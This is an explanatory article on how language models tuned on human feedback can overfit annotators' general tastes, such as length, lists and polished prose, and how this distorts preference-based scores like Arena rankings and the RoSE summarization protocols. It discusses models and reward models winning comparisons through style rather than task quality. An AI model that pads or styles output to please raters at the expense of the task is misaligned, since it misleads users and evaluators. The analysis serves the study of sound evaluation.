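# How language models tuned on human feedback overfit annotators' tastes, and how this distorts preference-based evaluation

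## How human preferences are used to train and to score language models

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, use human judgements both to train the models and to score them. During training, they show people, known as annotators, several responses to the same prompt, ask which is best, and adjust the model to produce responses more like the chosen ones. Afterwards, they ask annotators much the same question to find out whether the model has improved. An annotator's choice partly reflects how well a response did what the prompt asked, but it can also reflect a general preference, such as for longer or more confident text, that applies whatever the prompt. Training can make a model's responses fit these general preferences, so that the model wins more comparisons without doing its tasks any better.

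A small invented example shows where the liking enters. Someone gives a model this notice and asks for a short summary:

The town library will close on 3 March for roof repairs and reopen on 17 March. Borrowers can return books at the post office. The library will charge no fines during the closure.

Summary A is terse: "Library shut from 3 March for roof repairs, reopens 17 March. Return books at the post office. No fines meanwhile." Summary B is smoother: "The town library, a cherished part of the community, is preparing for important improvements to its building. Although the works will cause some temporary disruption, residents can look forward to a safer and more comfortable library when it reopens in March." B leaves out the closing date, the exact reopening date, where to return books and the pause in fines. Someone who hadn't seen the notice might still think B was the better summary.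 Suppose the annotator, who has seen the notice but is working quickly, picks B.

### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. Although the work is no longer current, its three steps cover the ways a choice like the one above can change a model.

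The first step is supervised tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good responses. For InstructGPT, people wrote these responses to about 13,000 prompts. A variant adds those of the model's own responses that annotators rated highly. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI used this variant for a version of GPT-3 called davinci-002. If response B gets a top mark, it joins the training set, and tuning then raises the probability of everything in the response, including the phrase "cherished part of the community".

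The second step trains a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Annotators only say which response they prefer, so the developer needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of one response beating another a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

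$$P(B \text{ beats } A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,B) - r(x,A))}}$$

If the two responses have equal scores, B has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.5 raises that to 62%, and a lead of 1 raises it to 73%. The lead is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator will choose B. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If B leads by 0.5, the penalty is 0.47 when the annotator chose B and 0.97 when the annotator chose A. Over many comparisons, training adjusts the scores to best predict what annotators choose.

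Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and had annotators rank four to nine responses to each, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it so that the human-written responses averaged zero. The training data record which response annotators preferred but not why. A reward model that fits the data perfectly has therefore learned all of the annotators' judgement, including their tastes. In practice, its score can come to depend almost entirely on the response rather than the prompt.

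The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process would chase whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves skills from the original training, the quantity to maximise is the average of

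$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would write $y$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the price of movement. If the starting model would write B once in a hundred attempts and the tuned model once in ten, the logarithm is about 2.3, and B must earn its keep after a deduction of $2.3\beta$. The deduction limits how far the model can drift. It is no help in choosing the direction, because a move towards padding costs exactly as much as an equally large move towards better summaries.

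Direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that *InstructionCP* (2024) outlines, tunes the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss is derived from the same Bradley–Terry formula.

### From a choice to a score

The simplest way to score a finished model is to have annotators rate its responses and take the average. The scale commonly runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), though Ouyang and colleagues used 1 to 7. Annotators need to carry a standard from one response to the next, and that standard can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes calling both responses bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. People's preferences between the models hardly changed, and in 2024 the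 stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

That steadiness is one reason to ask for comparisons instead. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a given opponent. Ouyang and colleagues reported that annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Because the win rate changes with the opponent, it means little unless the opponent is specified.

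To rank dozens of models at once, an evaluator needs a common scale. The best-known one belongs to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that academic researchers launched in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names afterwards, and by Arena's *FAQ* only votes cast before that point count. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the votes become a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry formula again, this time with one number per model in place of one per response, and look for the set of numbers under which the recorded votes are most probable. (The site began with Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, in which recent games weigh more; LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch.)

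Arena then stretches the numbers to resemble chess ratings, which Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call "a purely cosmetic transformation". On the chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A rating gap that looks large can correspond to a modest advantage. In a 2025 sample leaderboard that accompanies LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the first-place model had 1124 points and the tenth-place model had 1061. By the formula, the leader would win about 59% of the decisive votes between the two. Developers still care about such margins. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab used the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

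### What makes feedback unconstrained

Ratings and votes can both leave open what the annotator is supposed to judge. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, for example, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of annotators to rate overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria those annotators felt were important. With such unconstrained feedback, the annotator decides which criteria matter, how much each matters, and whether to check any of them. Hosking and colleagues point out that a single overall score hides the trade-offs between criteria, and that annotators look for shortcuts. An annotator can judge in seconds whether a summary flows, but needs minutes to check it against the source.

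A targeted evaluation specifies in advance which quality to measure and gives annotators a procedure for measuring it. For the library notice, annotators might answer four yes-or-no questions: does the summary give the closing date, the reopening date, the place to return books, and the rule on fines? Summary A scores four out of four and summary B scores zero, regardless of how pleasantly B reads.

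The InstructGPT annotators had detailed written instructions to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, but they still had to combine these criteria into a single preference. Researchers have not always said what that preference should measure. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and found that researchers aiming for "high-quality" or preferred outputs often gave little thought to whether people agree on what that means.

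There are good reasons to ask voters an open question. Arena's visitors ask for poems, code and travel plans, and Chiang and colleagues chose simple comparisons because it would be hard to set a consistent grading scheme for so many different people. Arena voters also write the prompts themselves, so they know what each prompt was for, whereas a hired annotator has to guess. Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This eases the worry that voters are careless more than the worry that their tastes skew the results, since experts may like smooth prose too.

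### Splitting a score into task quality and taste

A simple equation separates the two things that an unconstrained judgement mixes. Write the score that a judge gives to response $y$ for input $x$ as

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + t(y)$$

Here $q$ is task quality, how well the response does what this particular input asked for. The second term, $t$, is the judge's input-independent preference, the part of the judgement that would be the same whatever the prompt or source document. There is no $x$ in it. With made-up numbers for the two library summaries, on the same scale as the Bradley–Terry scores above:

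| Summary | Task quality $q$ | Input-independent preference $t$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (terse, complete) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B (smooth, nearly empty) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A comparison depends only on the difference:

$$s(x,B) - s(x,A) = [q(x,B) - q(x,A)] + [t(B) - t(A)] = -1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5$$

B wins 62% of the time, but A would win 73% of the time if annotators judged task quality alone. A model that held B's half-point lead on every prompt would score about 87 points above the other model on Arena's scale. Based on task quality alone, it would score about 174 points below.

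Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels out a judge's harshness, even if the judge grows harsher over the months, because harshness lowers both scores equally. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that relative votes are steady. The subtraction doesn't remove the influence of a judge's taste, which affects the two scores differently.

The equation is a simplification. Annotators may like length more when the prompt asks for an essay than when it asks for a date, in which case the two terms no longer add. Some preferences that don't depend on the prompt are also reasonable, since nearly all prompts call for grammatical sentences. Problems arise when differences in $t$ outweigh differences in $q$. Preferences alone cannot show when this happens, because one could move any amount that depends only on the response from $q$ to $t$ without changing any predicted choice. Separating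 the two terms requires another measurement, such as ratings from people who have not seen the notice.

A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Krippendorff's alpha measures inter-annotator agreement by comparing annotators' disagreement with the amount expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. High agreement makes a score more repeatable, but it does not show that the score measures task quality, because annotators may agree only because they all like smooth prose.

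### What "overfitting" means here

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model has fitted the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Ouyang and colleagues encountered this usual kind when they shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset. The same response appeared in several comparisons, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, which raised accuracy on held-out comparisons.

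In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, a study of how people score news summaries, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) used "overfit" differently when they warned that models tuned on human feedback "may overfit unconstrained human evaluation". Such a model has fitted a taste shared by the people who trained it and the people who test it, and it need not have memorised anything. Fresh test prompts do not expose this, since a new prompt changes $q(x,y)$ but not $t(y)$. If padding added 1.5 points to B's score in training, it will add about as much to a padded response's score on a new prompt.

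New annotators are a better check for overfitting, but only to the extent that their tastes differ from those of the original annotators. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data also carried out its main evaluations, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models trained on labels from four fifths of the original annotators also predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the models were not simply overfitting to their training annotators' preferences. These results are good evidence against overfitting to individual quirks. But the second group came from the same vendors, and neither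 test would detect overfitting to tastes common among such workers, or among people generally.

Narrower questions gave better evidence that InstructGPT had improved at its tasks. For tasks such as summarization, where the response should contain only information from the input, annotators marked whether it included anything made up. GPT-3's responses did in 41% of cases and InstructGPT's in 21%.

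## The summarization study that identified the problem

The warning about overfitting came from a project to collect dependable human scores for machine-written summaries. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called RoSE from about 22,000 scored summaries of news articles and chat dialogues. They wanted to measure salience, meaning whether a summary contains all the important information in the source and only that information. To see how much annotators' judgments depend on how they are asked, the team had workers from a single online pool judge summaries of 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard news dataset, under four protocols.

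| Protocol | Shown with the summary | What the annotator judged | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Nothing | How good it seemed as a summary of some longer news article | 0.35 |
| Ref-free | The article | How well it captured the article's key points | 0.22 |
| Ref-based | A reference | How similar its information was to the reference's | 0.27 |
| Atomic content units | A reference, split into single facts | Whether each fact was present | 0.76 |

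The references came with the dataset and were originally bullet-point highlights on the two news sites. Three annotators scored each summary from 1 to 5 under the first three protocols and answered yes or no for each fact under the fourth.

Annotators agreed with each other more when they had not seen the article (0.35) than when they had (0.22). Agreement on content units was higher, at 0.76, but that figure covers the whole RoSE collection, not only these 100 articles. It is also easier to agree on whether a text mentions Didier Drogba than on whether it deserves a four or a five.

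### Ratings of twelve systems

In the first round, Liu and colleagues compared 12 systems that developers had fine-tuned for the dataset, that is, trained further on CNN/DailyMail's own articles and references. They averaged each system's scores over the articles and then correlated the averages across systems:

| | Prior | Ref-free | Ref-based | Content units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-free | 0.926 | | | |
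| Ref-based | −0.061 | −0.247 | | |
| Content units | 0.048 | −0.093 | 0.762 | |
| Summary length | 0.833 | 0.875 | −0.550 | −0.296 |

(The content-unit score here is a normalised one, which marks down summaries longer than the reference.)

A system's score from people who had not seen the article almost perfectly predicted its score from people who had. Ref-free and Ref-based scores did not agree at all, though they should measure much the same thing.

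Twelve systems is a small sample. If we treat them as independent draws, a standard 95% interval for the 0.926 correlation between Prior and Ref-free runs from about 0.75 to 0.98, so that link is hard to dismiss. The interval for the −0.247 correlation runs from about −0.72 to 0.38, so the true value could be negative or positive. The uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals suggest, because several of the systems build on the same model, BART.

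The correlation is also weaker for individual summaries. Liu and colleagues correlated the Prior and Ref-free scores within each article, and the average correlation was 0.526. System-level scores are averaged over 100 articles, which cancels a lot of noise and leaves what the ratings have in common, so a high system-level correlation doesn't mean that annotators ignored the article each time.

The annotators had reason to skim the article. Liu and colleagues paid $1 to $3 per task, which was meant to equal $12 an hour and so allowed 5 to 15 minutes for each task. A Ref-free task in this round contained a full news article and a dozen summaries of around 70 words each.

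Liu and colleagues also looked at four annotators who had each judged about 20 examples. An annotator's Ref-free scores had a correlation of 0.404 with their own Prior scores, but only 0.188 with the other annotators' average Ref-free scores. So an annotator's opinion of a summary without the article predicted their score with the article better than the scores of other people who had read it did.

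This is good evidence that first impressions affect the rating. It is weaker evidence for overfitting to a shared taste, because it mostly reflects personal taste. The evidence for shared taste is the 0.926 figure, since averaging over annotators removed most of their individual quirks.

A more basic problem with treating the 0.926 correlation as proof of bias is that Prior doesn't measure only taste. Someone who hasn't seen the article can still notice that a summary rambles or repeats itself, and can guess what a report of a court case would need to include. If systems that write well also choose their facts well, Prior and Ref-free scores will rise together even if annotators' tastes don't bias their judgments.

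### What length explains

All 12 systems wrote more than the references did, averaging between 55.5 and 77.6 words against 54.9. The published correlations are enough to estimate what is left between two protocols, $a$ and $b$, after removing the part that a straight-line relation with length $L$ explains:

$$r_{ab \cdot L} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{aL}\,r_{bL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{aL}^2)(1 - r_{bL}^2)}}$$

The correlation between Prior and Ref-free drops from 0.93 to 0.74, so length accounted for a large part of their agreement but probably not all of it. The correlation between Ref-free and Ref-based rises from −0.25 to 0.58, so the annotators who had the article and those who had the reference seem to have disagreed mainly about how long a summary should be.

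Surprisingly, the figure for Prior and Ref-based goes from −0.06 to 0.86. Among systems of similar length, those that looked better to people who saw neither the article nor the reference also matched the reference better. These are rough estimates from 12 data points, and the true value behind the 0.58 could easily be zero. But they support the suspicion that Prior contains some information about quality.

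The annotators' preference for length was partly justified. In RoSE's published averages, systems that wrote longer summaries tended to cover a larger share of the reference facts, measured with no penalty for length (correlation 0.76). The system with the longest summaries covered 44% of the facts, and the one with the shortest covered 36%. An annotator who preferred longer summaries was, on the whole, preferring those that contained more of what the reference's writer thought important.

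The normalised score hides this because Liu and colleagues set its length penalty so that the score would stop correlating with length across individual summaries. By this measure, an annotator who fairly rewarded a long summary for its extra facts would look like someone swayed by padding. That choice partly explains the near-zero correlation between Ref-free and content units. Liu and colleagues can defend a penalty on the grounds that salience means including only the important information, so superfluous words should lower the score. But how much they should lower it depends on readers, and can't be determined by removing the correlation with length.

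Other work on summaries suggests that length is sometimes a proxy for content. For OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that always picking the longer summary would match an annotator's choice 56.9% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Length therefore helps only a little in predicting the choice. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed human judgements released by OpenAI and found that the least favoured summaries were too brief, strayed from the main point or contained invented facts, which an annotator can catch only by checking the source.

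*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that annotators rated hybrid summaries, which combined a language model's draft with human work, lower for overall quality than the drafts, even though the hybrids had fewer factual errors and less irrelevant material. The hybrids were shorter, so the lower ratings could reflect a bias toward length, but annotators also marked them down for missing information, which is a legitimate complaint.

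### GPT-3 against the smaller systems

In a second round on the same articles, Liu and colleagues added GPT-3 and T0, a model tuned on a mixture of standard language tasks. They compared these with two of the fine-tuned systems, BART and BRIO, and also had annotators rate the reference summaries. In this table, the content-unit score is the share of reference facts that a summary includes, with no length penalty.

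| Summaries by | Prior | Ref-free | Ref-based | Content units | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5% | 61.6 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

Annotators rated GPT-3's summaries highest whenever they worked without a reference summary and lowest whenever they used one. The reference summaries, the only ones written by people, came last under both protocols in which annotators could rate them.

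Length cannot explain GPT-3's lead over BART, because the two wrote equally long summaries. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) used different annotators and more recent articles, and also found that length explained little of the preference for GPT-3. Its GPT-3 summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's, but the difference in length between GPT-3's summary and the runner-up's barely correlated with the difference in votes (0.17 for CNN articles and 0.02 for BBC ones).

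The protocols favored different summaries of one football story in the study. According to the reference, Chelsea got no penalty when Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Oscar in the penalty area, and Didier Drogba replaced Oscar at half-time. Liu and colleagues split the reference into nine facts. BRIO's summary contained seven of them and GPT-3's contained three. GPT-3's summary didn't name Ospina or mention half-time, but it included television pundits' view that the collision deserved a penalty and perhaps a red card. Annotators rated GPT-3's summary higher than BRIO's, by 4.00 to 3.33 when they had the article and by 3.66 to 3.33 when they didn't.

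They were not obviously wrong. The reference's writer included the substitute and GPT-3's summary included the pundits, and a reader could reasonably want either. Content units measure how closely a summary follows one writer's selection of facts.

The table's first two columns give a crude way to split GPT-3's lead into taste and task quality. GPT-3 led BART by 0.14 when no annotators had seen the article and by 0.24 when all of them had. More than half of the lead was therefore present when annotators could not check facts against the article, which is what worried Liu and colleagues. But a lead that came only from taste should have stayed the same or shrunk once annotators could read the article, and this one grew. GPT-3's leads over BRIO (from 0.21 to 0.27) and T0 (from 0.39 to 0.52) grew too. Each average comes from 300 ratings, so changes this small may be due to chance. If the changes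 are real, they suggest that GPT-3's summaries had strengths that only a reader of the article could see.

### Whether feedback tuning was the cause

Liu and colleagues concluded cautiously that models adjusted by human feedback "may" overfit. Even so, they claimed more than they tested, because their experiment didn't isolate the cause they named.

The model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI tuned by the supervised method alone. According to OpenAI's model index, as quoted in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, a model's output had to score 7 out of 7 for overall quality to be used as a training example. Only the successor, text-davinci-003, went through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) states that the InstructGPT models then available to customers were trained on the same human feedback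 data as the published ones, using a "similar but slightly different training method".

A model can also pick up annotators' tastes this way, because annotators may give an output a 7 partly for its pleasant prose. Some of the top-rated outputs were probably summaries, since Ouyang and colleagues put summarization at 4.2% of the uses in their prompt data. But copying approved examples probably moves a model toward those tastes less strongly than reinforcement learning, which keeps searching for outputs that the reward model scores higher. The result may therefore understate what happens in models tuned by reinforcement learning, but it can't show this because the comparison included no such models.

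Liu and colleagues left a bigger gap by not including the untuned version of GPT-3. The tuned model differs from BART and BRIO in size and training text as well as in human feedback, and any of these differences could have made its prose more appealing.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned and untuned GPT-3 models on CNN/DailyMail. Given only an instruction, the largest untuned model scored 2.65 out of 5 for coherence and 3.50 for relevance, and annotators judged 76% of its summaries faithful to the article. The tuned model scored 4.15 for coherence and 4.60 for relevance, and annotators judged 99% of its summaries faithful. The untuned model often failed to follow the instruction. In one case, it wrote a summary and then added a question about the article's main idea.

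When Zhang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, most of the gap closed. The untuned model rose to 3.95 for coherence and 4.34 for relevance, against 4.13 and 4.49 for the tuned one, and the two were about equally faithful. So much of what tuning had added was an understanding of what the instruction asked for, which is task quality rather than taste. The small remaining gap might be taste, but they had annotators rate these summaries only with the article in view, so their figures cannot show whether it is.

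GPT-3's low scores against the references also have a simpler explanation. BART and BRIO had trained on thousands of CNN/DailyMail references and had learned what those references tend to include, while GPT-3 was given no examples. T0, which was tuned on ordinary task datasets instead of people's ratings, covered 29.5% of the reference facts, close to GPT-3's 26.8%. A model can therefore score badly on this measure without any feedback tuning.

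Goyal and colleagues have better evidence on this point. They scored T0 and GPT-3 with ROUGE-L, an automatic metric that counts overlapping words between a summary and its reference. T0 beat GPT-3 on the three datasets it had seen in training, with the largest gap on one-sentence BBC summaries, 35.8 to 20.6. GPT-3 scored slightly higher on Newsroom, the only dataset T0 had not seen, 22.2 to 21.4. A model's agreement with a dataset's references depends heavily on whether it was trained on them.

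### Whether the references are good enough

The reference summaries therefore matter a lot, and critics doubt that they are good enough. Goyal and colleagues call the supervision in news datasets "incidental" because researchers scraped whatever summary-like text appeared near an article. They showed people GPT-3, BRIO and T0 summaries of 100 CNN articles from 2022 and asked which were best and worst. By majority vote, GPT-3 was best for 58% of the articles, BRIO for 36% and T0 for 8%, with some ties. They concluded that readers may want a different style of summary from the one models learn from the datasets.

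The study by Goyal and colleagues is flawed as a reply to Liu and colleagues because it uses the kind of unconstrained evaluation that Liu and colleagues distrust. Goyal and colleagues deliberately gave annotators no definition of quality and told them to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web. The annotators' written reasons ease this concern a little. They often marked BRIO's BBC summaries as worst for misleading or incorrect information, so they were not judging on polish alone.

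Zhang and colleagues rated the references directly. The CNN/DailyMail references scored 3.20 for coherence and 3.94 for relevance, below nearly every system, and annotators judged only 84% of them faithful to the article. The same objection applies to the coherence and relevance scores as before, since annotators who dislike clipped bullet points will mark them down whatever they contain. Taste is a less likely explanation for the faithfulness figure, which measures whether the facts are right. Annotators judged only 37% of the BBC references in the XSum dataset faithful, but Liu and colleagues did not use XSum to compare the four protocols.

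The most informative test replaced the references with better ones. Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers $4 an article for summaries of about 50 words, and adjusted GPT-3's prompt until its summaries averaged 52 words against the writers' 53. Annotators then liked the two equally. Asked which summary contained more facts, they chose the freelancers' 51.1% of the time, so GPT-3 didn't match the writers on style alone. Liu and colleagues' table therefore doesn't show that people prefer machine prose. Human writing came last there because of the particular references used, and perhaps because they were short.

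Annotators' tastes also affected this test. They barely agreed on overall preference (alpha 0.07), and individual annotators consistently leaned towards either the writers or the model. One annotator had written summaries for the study in a loose, paraphrasing style, yet preferred GPT-3's more literal ones 57% of the time. Agreement on the question about facts was considerably higher, though still low, at 0.32.

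Zhang and colleagues therefore concluded, in response to a 2022 preprint of the RoSE study, that treating references as the ground truth "may be overly restrictive". If a model writes as well as a paid professional, scoring it by its similarity to one person's summary penalises it for differences that readers wouldn't mind.

Liu and colleagues concede much of this. They call salience subjective and accept that people do not always favour the references. They note that the older method they adapted used several references and weighted some facts more than others, whereas theirs uses one reference and weights every fact equally. They reply that a summarization task isn't fully defined until someone says what the summary should be like. On this view, the task in CNN/DailyMail is to write highlights like the ones those sites publish, and the references are the right standard for that task even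 if readers would prefer something else. It follows that researchers should use the dataset to test that task, not summarization in general.

The reply works as a defence of the method, and it also explains a disagreement over automatic metrics. Goyal and colleagues found that the metrics failed badly on GPT-3's summaries, while Liu and colleagues found that several did reasonably well. How good a metric looks depends on which human judgements it is compared with. ROUGE-1, a relative of ROUGE-L, ranked the 12 fine-tuned systems much as the Ref-based annotators did (a rank correlation of 0.84), but its ranking had a weak negative correlation with that of the Ref-free annotators (−0.21).

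But the reply weakens the claim that GPT-3 overfit to annotators' tastes. If the references define a particular task, then GPT-3, which had no examples of that task, was doing a different one. Its low score shows that annotators' general approval is a poor guide to how well a model writes CNN highlights. The score would show that GPT-3 had learned to please annotators at the expense of the task only if GPT-3 had been attempting the task being scored.

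All of these figures describe models from 2022 or earlier. Later researchers have reused RoSE without repeating the comparison of protocols. For example, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) used its content-unit labels as the correct answers when testing GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. A cleaner version of the original experiment would take one model before and after preference tuning, show both versions the same few references, hold their summaries to the same length and run all four protocols. If tuning had taught the model only to please, it would raise the model's Prior and Ref-free scores but not its content-unit score.

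## Which response features people and model judges favour

Annotators in the RoSE study rated longer summaries higher, but with only 12 systems, the study could not show whether they preferred the length itself or the added content. Other researchers have looked for such preferences in much larger collections of choices, and have run experiments that change only one feature of a response.

### Features found without choosing them in advance

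Most studies of annotators' tastes start from a feature that the researchers already suspect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead found features automatically. They took pairs of responses from seven preference datasets, turned each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. For each feature, GPT-5 described how the two responses differed in five pairs where the feature was strong, for example "uses emojis". A smaller version of GPT-5 applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped any feature whose description didn't fit.

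Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of beating another of the same length. The table lists some of the largest effects, in percentage points of win rate.

| Dataset | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); stressing sustainability (−34) |
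| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32); declining to give an opinion (−14) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31); a long explanation or anecdote (+29) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-style answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
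| Tulu 3 | Fluent, coherent language (+43) | A short, minimal response (−34) |

HH-RLHF is an early collection of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF also focuses on safety. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators talked to models about topics that involve values. In the Reddit data, the preferred comment of each pair is the one with more upvotes. Tulu 3 is a mixture of data for training open models.

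These effects are correlations, so a feature may only accompany whatever swayed the annotator. As one independent check, Movva and colleagues used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices, which had not been used by the program. A model judge matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The matching was therefore generous, but the program had clearly identified some of the annotators' reasons.

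Several of the largest effects are hardly matters of taste. A person can prefer a multi-sentence answer to a bare "yes" on a question about religion without having a special liking for multi-sentence answers. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The table therefore can't show how a preference for lists compares with a preference for correct answers.

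### Length

Responses that win comparisons tend to be longer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across about 50,000 Arena votes, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. The gap was wider, 325 words to 239, in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each model's responses with a fixed set. In Hosking and colleagues' data from 2023, quality ratings rose with length until the responses became repetitive.

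A longer response may win because it says more, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to add length alone in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Arena, then told it to make each answer longer and change nothing else. Any rewriting can alter a response in unintended ways, so they also had GPT-4o shorten the long version again and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair. When a majority preferred one version, it was the longer one only 34% of the time. Four reward models favoured the longer version 60% of the time on average.

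So people seem to like longer responses mainly for their content, whereas the reward models had come to favour length itself. But the rewrites didn't always change length alone. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a plain sentence about exercise reducing stress becomes one about "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress". An annotator could reject that for being stilted, not for its length.

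The annotators also often disagreed with each other. The published agreement rate for length is 71.9%, counting a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds, so only about one pair in six got a unanimous vote. The study's headline figure is that reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases across all the features it tested. But if three different people would often have reversed the majority verdict, even an excellent reward model would often differ from it. The gap between 34% and 60% is more trustworthy because averaging over many pairs removes much of that noise.

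Model judges differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired 50 answers with expansions about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. A judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Soumik interprets Claude's score as a preference for concise answers. That score reflects a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance, but the gap between it and the two highest scores is too large to dismiss.

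Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers down to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. This is evidence that GPT-4o and Claude reward extra content without rewarding extra words. It is only weak evidence that the other three reward content, because a judge that simply preferred longer answers would also choose the complete version.

### Formatting

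Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also counted how often formatting and some other surface features appeared in the responses judges preferred and those they rejected. The middle columns below give the percentage of preferred and rejected responses with each feature.

| Feature | People, Arena | GPT-4, AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo's choice of the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6 / 4.5 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 89.5% |
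| Lists | 38.8 / 31.7 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 75.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5 / 15.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 80.5% |
| Emojis | 0.7 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 86.8% |
| Links | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 87.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 88.8% |

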